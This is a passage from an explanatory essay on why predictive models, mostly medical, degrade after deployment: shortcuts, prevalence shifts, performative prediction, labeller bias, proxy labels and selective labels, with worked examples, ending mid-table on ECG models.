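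DeGrave and colleagues also warn that some shortcuts still work at another hospital. A network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray in either dataset. If men are more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both datasets, a network that partly relies on sex will look accurate in both. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

### Newer models for chest X-rays

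Larger models still have this problem. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits a normal chest X-ray to add a single disease. If a model reads each disease from its own signs, adding fluid to the lungs should not change its prediction of a hernia. In every model tested, adding one disease changed the predictions for all the others. Ark+, a foundation model (one trained on broad data for many uses), was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for all the other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles. The models probably learned these shortcuts from diseases that tend to occur together in the training data, so the shortcuts would mislead most where that pattern differs. Unintended changes in the edited images could also cause some of the effect.

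*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a comparison across four public X-ray collections in which no network design was consistently robust to a change of collection. The comparison traced the failures mainly to the datasets. This fits what Zech and colleagues found when they changed the pneumonia rates but not the network.

A model can also score well on average at the new hospital and still rely on a shortcut. In work presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, MIT researchers trained thousands of models on data from one setting, then searched data from a second setting for cases on which the best models did badly. They excluded cases that were simply hard to classify. Jarvis reports in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the model with the best average could be the worst one for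 6–75% of the new data. Because the algorithm looks for such reversals, the 75% figure shows how bad the problem can get, and a typical hospital may see much less of it.

Careful data collection does help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each test for one technical cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If a classifier can separate the COVID-19 films from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, contained both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts, while three collections curated by medical professionals contained neither. A developer can run this check before deployment, but only for cues that someone has thought of.

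### Inputs that arrive later than the archive suggests

A model can also lose accuracy when the machine and the patients stay the same but some data become available later than the archive suggests. Suppose a model predicts at noon which patients will get worse. A nurse takes a blood sample at 11:00, the laboratory reports the result at 14:00, and the archive files the result under 11:00. A developer who reconstructs the noon record from the archive will include the result, even though the field is still empty on the ward at noon. Because every fold of the archive contains the result, cross-validation doesn't show how the model performs without it.

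*Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) compared archived hospital records with a near-real-time feed to see how much such differences matter. The two sources differed because staff add or revise some entries later and because the live feed had faults. A hospital can fix the feed, for instance by running the same processing code on live and archived data. The study suggests making the model depend less on entries that change later. The overall loss of performance was small, so a difference in timing need not be serious. The effect depends on how heavily the model uses the affected inputs. A later section describes a more troubling case, a sepsis model that uses antibiotic orders.

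### An eye-screening tool in Thai clinics

Sometimes the live measurement is too poor for the model to use. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google tool that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who typically replied within one or two weeks if the pictures looked normal. The tool could in principle return a result in less than ten minutes, with accuracy above 90%. Over eight months, the researchers visited 11 clinics, where they watched nurses use the tool and interviewed them.

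The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an April 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the tool rejected more than a fifth of the images in the clinics, where nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse described getting through only ten patients in the first two hours.

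Cross-validation on clean scans could not have predicted this. When every test image is good enough to grade, the model never has to reject one, so the score doesn't reflect rejections. Suppose a tool rejects 20% of images and is right about 95% of those it accepts. It then gives a correct answer to only 76% of patients, and the outcome for those whose images were rejected depends on what the clinic does next. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team changed this step by having eye specialists review the rejected images together with the patient's records, so that a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral.

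The model itself may have worked well. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 Thai patients between December 2018 and March 2020 and measured 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy. A tool can thus classify well in live use and still cause needless journeys and long queues, which someone has to observe the clinic to find.

### How common the condition is

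Moving a model to a new setting can change how often its alarms are correct, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a specialist clinic uses a model with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 on 1,000 patients, 20% of whom have the disease. The model flags 160 of the 200 ill patients and 80 of the 800 healthy ones, so 160 of its 240 alarms are correct, a positive predictive value of 67%.

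The health service then offers the test to the general public, where 2% have the disease. Among 1,000 people, it flags 16 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are healthy. Now only 16 of 114 alarms are correct, or 14%. In general:

$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

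Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition. A doctor who is used to two out of three alarms being correct will now find that about six out of seven are false.

In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold separately at each site so that the model would catch about 95% of cases. For the network trained at Mount Sinai, 48.2% of alarms were correct there, but only 1.1% were correct in Indiana, where about 1% of films showed pneumonia. Most of that drop came from Indiana's lower prevalence, since even with its Mount Sinai specificity of 43%, only about 1.7% of the network's Indiana alarms would have been correct. The rest came from worse performance, as its specificity in Indiana was only 9%.

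A change in prevalence alone is label shift, so a team that knows the new prevalence can apply the formula before deployment. The formula assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which is often doubtful. People at a specialist clinic tend to have more advanced disease than those in a screening programme, and advanced disease is usually easier to detect. Both prevalence and sensitivity may therefore be lower in the general public, and the true figure would then be below 14%.

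### Conditions that never vary in the data

A developer can measure prevalence and adjust for it, but a condition that was the same for everyone in the dataset is harder to deal with. Suppose a clinic tells all its patients to fast before a blood sugar test, and a developer uses its records to build a model that flags diabetes. A second clinic takes blood at any time of day. A healthy person whose fasting reading would be 5.5 might have a reading of 7.5 an hour after lunch, and the model would flag them.

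Let the reading be r = u + m·a, where u is the person's fasting level, m is the effect of the meal, and a is 1 if they have just eaten and 0 if they have not. In the training data, a is always 0, so m drops out of every reading, and m = 0 fits the data as well as m = 2. Adding a column for fasting would not help, because it would contain the same value in every row. Cross-validation can't test the effect either, since nobody in any fold had just eaten.

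A recruitment rule has the same effect on the mix of people. Dockès and colleagues discuss a 2017 million-dollar competition to predict lung cancer from chest scans. Participants had to be smokers without recent problems such as pneumonia. In ordinary patients, the winning model might misclassify another disease as cancer, and the held-out scans could not reveal this.

*External Validity*, a short article on why models degrade after launch, calls this a question of context validity, a term from the political scientists Egami and Hartman. A study of 20-year-olds in Florida does not directly show how 30-year-olds in Colorado will behave, because age and place may both matter and neither varies in the study.

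The obvious remedy is to collect data under more varied conditions. But Dockès and colleagues note that clinical research often selects very similar participants, because this reduces random variation and makes a treatment's effect easier to detect. This is sensible for a trial, but a model trained on such data can perform poorly on a wider range of patients, as the schizophrenia trials in a later section show. A second, independent dataset may not help if it has the same gap. For example, if people with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, they will be missing from most studies of the disease.

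The data can also all come from one stage of care. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain into the chest, so many archived X-rays of collapsed lungs show a drain. Zech and colleagues point out that a model may learn to detect the drain. Such a model could do well at many hospitals, as long as the X-rays come from patients already in treatment. In an emergency department, it could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis because they don't have a drain yet.

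### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Treatment prompted by a model can also change the labels used to evaluate it. Suppose a hospital's archive shows that, out of every 100 patients a model would have flagged, 40 went on to have a crisis. Cross-validation correctly gives a positive predictive value of 40%. Once the hospital starts using the model, doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents half of the crises. Now only 20 of every 100 flagged patients have one, so the measured positive predictive value falls to 20%, even though the model is as good as before at identifying patients who would have a crisis without treatment.

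Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it aims to predict. They write D(θ) for the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the distribution that its own deployment brings about:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\ \ell(Z; \theta)$$

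Here Z is a case with its input and outcome, and ℓ is the loss. Unlike in ordinary supervised learning, the distribution depends on θ, so changing the model changes the data on which it should be judged.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with a similar title, split this risk into two parts. Let φ stand for whatever model or practice was in use when the archive was made:

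$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi)) + \big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\varphi))\big]$$

Cross-validation estimates the term outside the brackets, which is the new model's loss under the old practice. The term inside the brackets is the change that deployment causes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the available data in general give no information about how a different model would perform once deployed.

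Teams usually respond to a falling score by retraining on recent data, which can do harm here. In the hospital example, the new records show a crisis rate of 20% among the kind of patients the model used to flag. If the alarm threshold is 30%, the retrained model no longer flags them. Doctors stop the extra treatment, the rate returns to 40%, and the next round of retraining brings the alarms back. No prediction for these patients can be accurate, because their crisis rate is 20% when the model flags them and 40% when it doesn't.

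The cycle comes from the sharp threshold. In the 1950s, the economists Grunberg and Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon showed that if the outcome responds continuously to the prediction, at least one prediction will come true after people have acted on it, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount. Suppose doctors give more care the higher the predicted risk, so that a prediction of p prevents a share p of the crises. The crisis rate is then 0.4 × (1 − p), which equals p when p is about 28.6%. Repeated retraining approaches this value. An initial prediction of 40% leads to a rate of 24%, a prediction of 24% leads to 30.4%, and a prediction of 30.4% leads to 27.8%.

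Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version for models with many parameters. Repeated retraining settles on one model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved like a bowl, with a single lowest point) and if a slight change in the model changes the data only slightly after deployment. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining can fail to settle. They call the model it settles on performatively stable, meaning that no other available model does better on the data that this model's deployment produces. Another model might still have a lower loss on the different data that its own deployment would produce.

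A model can also have a low loss because its predictions changed the outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Suppose 10% of a group would default at the normal interest rate. The bank mistakenly predicts 20%, raises the interest rate, and 20% default. The model now looks perfectly calibrated for this group, and the bank's live data no longer show the original mistake.

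For this reason, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions should treat the deployment of a predictive model as a change of policy and measure its effect on people's outcomes. It cites Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts, which one study suggested had little or no effect on students' success. In the hospital example, the alarms' effect is the difference between 40 crises without them and 20 with them. The hospital's live records contain only the 20. To estimate the 40, it needs comparable patients whose doctors did not act on the alarms.

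## When the labeller changes

A model can also fail because someone else now decides which answers are right, even if the equipment, the cases and the way people act on its predictions stay the same. In cross-validation, the same labeller supplies the answers for training and testing, so that labeller's habitual mistakes count as correct in both. Maghool and Ceravolo note in *The Gold in Bias* (2026) that standard performance scores rest on the assumption that labels reliably represent the truth.

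### A model that copies its labeller's mistakes

A surveying firm wants a model that flags damp houses from survey forms, which record indoor humidity and whether the walls have wooden panelling. Its archive covers 1,000 new houses and 1,000 old ones, and 100 houses in each group are damp. All the damp houses are humid and none of the dry ones are. The firm's inspectors look for stains on bare walls, so they record every panelled house as dry. None of the new houses have panelling, but 30 of the damp old ones do. The model learns to flag humid houses unless they have panelling, a rule that reproduces the inspectors' labels exactly.

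| | Damp houses | Damp according to inspectors | Flagged by model | Sensitivity, inspectors' labels | Sensitivity, true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New houses | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| Old houses | 100 | 70 | 70 | 100% | 70% |
| All houses | 200 | 170 | 170 | 100% | 85% |

Cross-validation shows perfect sensitivity for both groups, because the inspectors ignored panelled houses in every fold. A new inspector with a moisture meter, who misses nothing, finds that the model catches only 70% of the damp old houses. Comparing the groups beforehand would not have raised suspicion, because the archive's damp rates of 10% for new houses and 7% for old ones look like a real difference between the houses.

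Cross-validation would even lead the firm to reject a better model. A rule that flagged every humid house would find all 200 damp ones, but 30 of those correct alarms would count as false when scored against the inspectors' labels, lowering the rule's measured positive predictive value to 85%.

Checking cases where the model and the label disagree can find occasional labelling mistakes, but it would find nothing at this firm because the model and the inspectors never disagree. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), which studies models that outline regions of images, reports that such audits underestimate severe bias when the model has learned the corrupted labels.

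Labels can change because a new labeller has different habits or because an organisation adopts a new written definition. A label can also be a proxy for what users want, and the error then appears when someone measures what they want directly.

### Eleven consultants and the same sixty cases

Experienced specialists often disagree about the same cases, and models trained on their labels inherit the disagreement. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used labels from 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital, who had each graded the same 60 snapshots of patient readings, such as heart rate, blood pressure and drug doses. The grades ran from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades and ran all 11 models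 on 2,600 cases from HiRID, an outside intensive-care dataset.

They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. If two doctors rate the same patients, each calls half of them severe, and they agree on 70%, then the agreement expected by chance is 50% and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

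Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two labellers, averaged 0.255 across all pairs of models on the HiRID cases, with individual pairs ranging from −0.01 to 0.48. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement in larger groups, was 0.383 on the Glasgow data and 0.236 on HiRID. Each model matched its own consultant's grades about 50–77% of the time, but those scores did not show how the models would differ from one another.

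Consultants 2 and 8 differed in how often they used the most severe grade, and their models differed in the same direction. Consultant 2 gave that grade to six of the 60 cases, while consultant 8 gave it to only one. Their models were among the three that best reproduced their own consultant's labels. On the HiRID cases, consultant 2's model gave the most severe grade to 11.2% of patients and consultant 8's model gave it to 1.5%.

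All the models had the same training inputs and the same test inputs, so the move to another hospital cannot by itself explain why their predictions differed. The different labels are the obvious cause. But with only 60 training cases, a few labels can change a model greatly, so models trained on larger datasets might differ less.

Sylolypavan and colleagues also compared the grades with the patients' outcomes. Within the hour, half of the HiRID patients left intensive care alive and half died. Agreement between the models (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.174 for the discharges and 0.267 for the deaths. If grade A counts as a prediction of discharge and grade E as a prediction of death, consultant 1's model was right about 337 of 1,300 discharges and 229 of 1,300 deaths. These low scores are weaker evidence about labellers, because the patients came from a different hospital and the consultants had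 graded how ill a patient was rather than predicting the next hour's outcome. A later section describes a design that separates labeller effects from input effects.

A change of staff can cause the same problem within one organisation. *HERO* (2026) warns that when a company evaluates two versions of a model at different times, part of the difference in results may come from a different mix of labellers. Suppose a strict labeller approves 60% of a model's answers and a lenient one approves 80% of the same answers. If the strict labeller does four fifths of the work in the first round and one fifth in the second, the approval rate rises from 64% to 76% with no improvement in the model.

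Even a single labeller's standard can drift. In *Zones of (un)certainty*, a study of people who label medical data, one participant said that annotators may judge the same data differently two days later.

### A new written definition

Suppose one hospital defines a fever as 38°C or more and trains a model to predict which patients will develop one after surgery. A second hospital uses 37.5°C. Of 1,000 patients, 100 reach 38°C and another 60 peak between the two thresholds. Even a model that predicted the first hospital's labels perfectly would find only 100 of the second hospital's 160 cases, or 62.5%.

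This is the easiest change of labeller to handle. If the first hospital kept the temperatures, an analyst can relabel the archive under the new definition and run cross-validation again without collecting new cases. That isn't possible if the archive contains only "fever" and "no fever". Relabelling is also rarely possible when the labels depend on a person's habits, which nobody has written down. Some definitions, such as that of sepsis, are disputed, which matters for a warning model in a later section.

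### Cost as a stand-in for health

Sometimes a label accurately records something other than what the model is meant to find. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. The algorithm was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but its developers trained it to predict medical costs.

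The researchers linked the algorithm's scores to the later costs and health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm looked unbiased when judged by cost, since Black patients in the top 5% of risk scores cost an average of $35,541 in the following year and white patients in that group cost $34,059. But the patients' health showed a clear bias. At the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

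Both results arise because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in the health system. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore rank Black patients below equally ill white patients, even though race was not an input. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin, which raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

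Cross-validation against cost would have missed the bias, which the researchers found by scoring the same patients against a second label. They then trained new models on two thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The 3% of patients ranked highest by a model trained to predict total cost accounted for 16.5% of all costs, while the top 3% from a model trained to predict active chronic conditions accounted for 12.1%. A developer judging by cost would choose the cost model, but Black patients made up 14.1% of its top group, compared with 26.7% of the chronic-conditions model's.

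Held-out data can thus reveal that a label is a poor stand-in for the goal if the dataset also records something closer to that goal. The count of chronic conditions is also imperfect, since it misses undiagnosed illnesses, but blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same risk score. Using cost as the label had some justification, since the programme aimed partly to reduce spending and much of the industry used the same measure.

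Child protection has a similar gap. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studies a hotline whose workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect need a home visit. Their model predicts whether the child will go into foster care, but some children at risk could stay with their families if they had other help. The paper reports cases that hotline workers treated as high risk but that models trained on foster placement did not.

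### When automated tests supply the label

A program can also be the labeller. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for AI coding agents, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects and counts a solution as correct if it passes automated tests. In practice, a project's maintainers decide whether to accept a change.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares these two standards. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. Of the 296, 265 had passed the automated tests, and the other 31 had failed and served as a check on the tests.

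The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and said they would merge 68% of them. METR used this as the baseline, so a model whose changes the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. Of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, the maintainers would have merged about a third to a half, depending on the model. After the adjustment, the rejection rate for these changes was roughly half. Across all tasks, the models' adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points lower based on the maintainers' reviews than based on the tests.

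Some rejected changes were merely untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code, or failed to fix the original problem even though they passed the tests. A developer who used these tests both to train and to score a model would count all these changes as successes.

The study is limited to one benchmark, one way of running the agents, and models released no later than September 2025, so later models may do better. The agents had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise after feedback, and METR does not present the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. The maintainers lacked their usual automated checks. They may also have recognised some of the human-written changes, which could have raised the baseline and made the adjusted gap look larger. However, they ignored missing tests, which favoured the AI-written changes.

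Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a task whose tests require a function with a specific name, so many valid solutions fail. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, this probably happens because developers wrote such tests to check one particular change, not to define a general standard. In METR's check of changes that had failed, the maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 problems. At least in that sample, the tests were too lenient much more often than they were too strict.

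### Whether disagreement averages out

Disagreement between labellers is noise that averages out with enough labels if their errors are independent. For example, if each labeller independently gets 20% of cases wrong, a majority vote is wrong about 5.8% of the time with five labellers and about 1.2% with 11.

A model can average out random errors too. Suppose the inspectors had missed 30 of the damp old houses by chance. Among humid old houses, 70% would then have the label "damp", so the model would predict "damp" for all 100. Cross-validation would understate its accuracy by counting 30 correct alarms as false.

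But the inspectors all ignored panelling. A majority vote of 11 such inspectors misses the same 30 houses as one inspector does.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate these kinds of error with a formula:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Y is the label that person i gives item j on occasion t, and μ is the item's true value. β is error caused by the item itself, such as by its ambiguity, ρ is the person's stable tendency, and σ is momentary error from causes such as tiredness. Averaging over many people shrinks σ. It removes ρ only if their tendencies cancel out, and it leaves β unchanged because everyone who labels the item shares it. The missed damp is part of β. In a dataset where several people judged how pairs of sentences relate, Chew and colleagues found evidence of all three kinds of error.

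*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017) compared doctors' grades of diabetic eye disease with a consensus that retinal specialists had reached by adjudication. A majority vote of three ophthalmologists agreed with the consensus better than individual ophthalmologists did. The vote's weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that treats a near miss as less serious than a large error, was 0.87. But disagreements were more common among patients whose disease was serious enough for a referral, so a model trained on the votes would have had the least reliable labels in the cases where mistakes matter most.

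A method that assumes reviewers judge independently can also become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label if they share a persistent bias, as Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER*. AI reviewers may share such a bias because they come from the same model family or learned from similar data.

Suppose a label has a 50% chance of being right, and each reviewer judges it correctly 80% of the time. If five independent reviewers approve it, the chance that it is right rises to 99.9%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of a shared bias that makes every reviewer approve the label whether or not it is right. Five approvals then raise the chance to only about 80%. With 20 approvals, it falls to 52%, because at least one of 20 independent reviewers would probably have disagreed, so unanimous approval suggests the bias.

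Yang and colleagues show that asking someone to produce a new label can sometimes settle a question that further reviews of the old label cannot. This works only if the new labeller is less affected by the bias, which a record of agreement can't establish. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that experts may be consistent because they share a mistaken belief, and that the observed data alone cannot rule this out.

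Choosing the most consistent labellers doesn't remove a shared bias either. Sylolypavan and colleagues trained a model on the majority vote of all 11 consultants, and it scored 0.254 on the HiRID cases. When they trained on the vote of only those consultants whose grades a model could reproduce well, the score was 0.438. The selection probably removed some erratic grading, although the small training set makes the size of the gain uncertain. But the damp inspectors would have passed the same check perfectly, because a model can reproduce their labels exactly.

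### When no labeller is clearly right

In the damp example, a moisture meter can settle disputes, but many tasks have no such check. Chew and colleagues distinguish tasks with one true label per item from tasks where the true label can differ between people, such as judging whether a post is hate speech, and provide a diagnostic for which description better fits a set of labels. Combining labels can bring an analyst closer to the truth when there is only one, but when people validly differ, a 6–5 vote records the majority's view and discards the other five.

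When labellers disagree on a task, a model's score means little unless it is reported with the labeller's identity. If a model agrees with one reader on 90% of posts and with another on 60%, neither figure is its general accuracy. The developer can report both figures, or train the model to predict how opinions divide. Whether the model has a bias that appears only at deployment depends on whose judgement it is meant to match there.

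Sylolypavan and colleagues looked for a "super expert" whose grades could serve as the standard. They did not know which consultants were more senior, so they checked whether the models that best reproduced their own labeller's grades also did best on outside cases. The correlation was 0.51 in one test and −0.51 in another. With only 11 models, this evidence is weak, but it does not support letting one consultant overrule the rest.

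The paper suggests that the differences between consultants 2 and 8 may reflect valid clinical judgements. Patient outcomes can only partly settle the question, because discharge, unlike death, is another doctor's decision. A hospital choosing between the models trained on their labels is also choosing how readily to classify a patient as severely ill. The models' similar scores don't help with that choice, because each model was scored against its own labeller.

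## When outcomes are known only for cases someone chose to check

Every house in the surveying firm's archive had a label, even if some were wrong. In other archives, many cases have no label because an earlier decision determined whether anyone would learn the answer. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if a judge releases them. A hospital learns for certain whether a patient's heart arteries are blocked only if doctors order an invasive test. Selective labels are labels that exist only for cases an earlier decision-maker chose to test, treat or release.

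*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem in machine learning, using bail as an example. Medical researchers already knew it as verification bias, which Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed in 1983.

Cross-validation can only score cases that have a label, so every fold consists of cases someone chose to check. Suppose judges released 600 of 1,000 defendants and jailed the other 400, so the court has outcomes only for the 600. In ten-fold cross-validation, each fold holds 60 released defendants and no jailed ones. The score measures the model's accuracy on people whom judges thought safe to release, but the court wants to use the model on all defendants. Chen, Li and Mao (2025) note in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* that the error on labelled cases may differ from the true error even with unlimited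 data.

The two groups can differ in ways the records don't show. A judge may release a defendant because a parent and an employer came to the hearing, and nobody writes that down. The defendant's file may then look identical to that of someone who was detained without such support, but only the released defendant has an outcome.

### Verification bias in medical tests

Doctors usually recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only if the level of PSA in a man's blood is above some threshold, so they know little about cancer in men below it. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* uses this as a typical example of verification bias.

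Suppose 1,000 people take a screening test, and 200 test positive. Doctors check 180 of the positives and find that 90 are ill. They check only 80 of the 800 negatives and find that 4 are ill. Among the people checked, 90 of the 94 who were ill had tested positive, a sensitivity of 96%, and 76 of the 166 who were healthy had tested negative, a specificity of 46%.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that Begg and Greenes's correction assumes unchecked people are as likely to be ill as checked people with the same test result. Half of the checked positives were ill, so about 100 of all 200 positives should be. One in 20 of the checked negatives was ill, so about 40 of all 800 negatives should be. The corrected sensitivity is 100 out of 140, or 71%, and the corrected specificity is 760 out of 860, or 88%.

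The positive predictive value is 50% with or without the correction. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, predictive values stay unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets checked, but not if doctors also act on other information about the patient, as they normally do.

In a study of needle biopsies for breast cancer, *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the correction lowered sensitivity from 97% to 86% and barely changed specificity. The correction is unstable when few ill people test negative. In the example above, finding 3 ill people instead of 4 among the checked negatives would have raised the corrected sensitivity to 77%, and finding 5 would have lowered it to 67%.

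Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 26% of 145 studies from 1976–1980 had unrecognised verification bias, and another in which 54% of 112 studies in major journals had the bias. These counts are old, and practice may have improved.

Some developers record every untested patient as healthy. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women have a heart condition, and doctors test 80% of the ill men but only 40% of the ill women. The records then show the condition in 16% of men and 8% of women, and a model that reproduces this false difference scores well in every fold. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) calls this disparate censorship and cites evidence that doctors undertest women for cardiovascular disease.

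### A disease the input cannot show

Selective testing can also make a model rank patients in the wrong order. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show how this happens when some cases of a disease cannot be detected from the model's input. In their study, the input is an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some heart disease leaves no trace on an ECG, and doctors suspect it because of symptoms or blood tests the model never receives.

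Let π be the share of people who have the invisible disease, whatever their ECG looks like. Among people with ECG x, let a(x) be the chance that doctors test someone who has the invisible disease, and b(x) the chance that they test someone who doesn't. Bayes' rule gives the odds of invisible disease in each group:

$$\text{tested: } \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{a(x)}{b(x)} \qquad\qquad \text{untested: } \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{1-a(x)}{1-b(x)}$$

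If 10% of 1,000 people with normal ECGs have the invisible disease, and doctors test 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't, they test 80 people with the disease and 90 without it. The prevalence is then 47% (80 of 170) among the tested and 2.4% (20 of 830) among the untested. The formula gives the same 47% for the tested, since multiplying odds of 1/9 by 8 gives odds of 8/9.

The ranking can reverse only if testing rates depend on the ECG. Suppose there is also a second disease that does show on ECGs, affecting 5% of people with normal ECGs and 30% of people with abnormal ones. The invisible disease still affects 10% of each group, and nobody has both diseases. Doctors test 90% of all people with abnormal ECGs, but test people with normal ECGs at the rates above.

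| ECG | Tested | Ill among the tested | Untested | Ill among the untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (1,000 people) | 170 | 85 (50%) | 830 | 65 (8%) |
| Abnormal (1,000 people) | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |

A model trained on the tested patients learns to associate a normal ECG with higher risk. This association holds among tested patients because doctors had a good reason to test the few with normal ECGs. In cross-validation, the model's AUROC is about 0.53, slightly better than chance. Among untested patients, those with abnormal ECGs have five times the risk of those with normal ECGs, and the model's AUROC is about 0.35, worse than chance.

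Schubert and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they calculated the ideal risk score for tested patients directly, so model-fitting errors could not affect the results. When the invisible disease accounted for 70% of all illness and testing was fully targeted, the score's AUROC among untested patients was 0.38. The AUROC did not fall below 0.5 with random testing, or with targeted testing when the illness was entirely visible. With fully targeted testing, it fell below 0.5 once invisible cases made up about 35–40% of the illness.

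### Heart patients with and without a catheter

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in real emergency-department records. They started with three ECG models already trained on large collections of recordings, and trained them further on patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart's arteries. The models learned to predict whether a patient would receive a stent or bypass surgery within 10 days. The data covered 2,437 visits with catheterisation and 65,854 with neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

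The three models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients. Untested patients had no catheterisation result to use as a label, so the researchers used major adverse cardiovascular events within 30 days, which untreated heart disease can lead to. The AUROCs for these events were 0.381 to 0.478, so untested patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events. The AUROCs for death within 30 days were 0.387 to 0.442.

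The two sets of figures measure different outcomes, so they don't isolate the effect of selective testing. A missed blockage does not always cause an event within a month, and events have other causes. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that when unchecked people are judged by a different standard, the bias can go in either direction. Random noise in the second outcome would only pull the AUROC towards 0.5, but a systematic difference between the outcomes could explain a value of 0.381. For instance, if surgeons avoid operating on the frailest patients, a model trained to predict operations might give low scores to the people most likely to die.

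In a second experiment, Schubert and colleagues kept the outcome the same but changed what the models had learned to predict. They trained models on ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, using a dataset in which every patient's arteries had been examined, and tested the models on the emergency-department patients.

| Condition the model learned to predict | AUROC for 30-day events, catheterised | AUROC for 30-day events, untested |
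|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a blocked artery (OMI) | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.402 | 0.310 |
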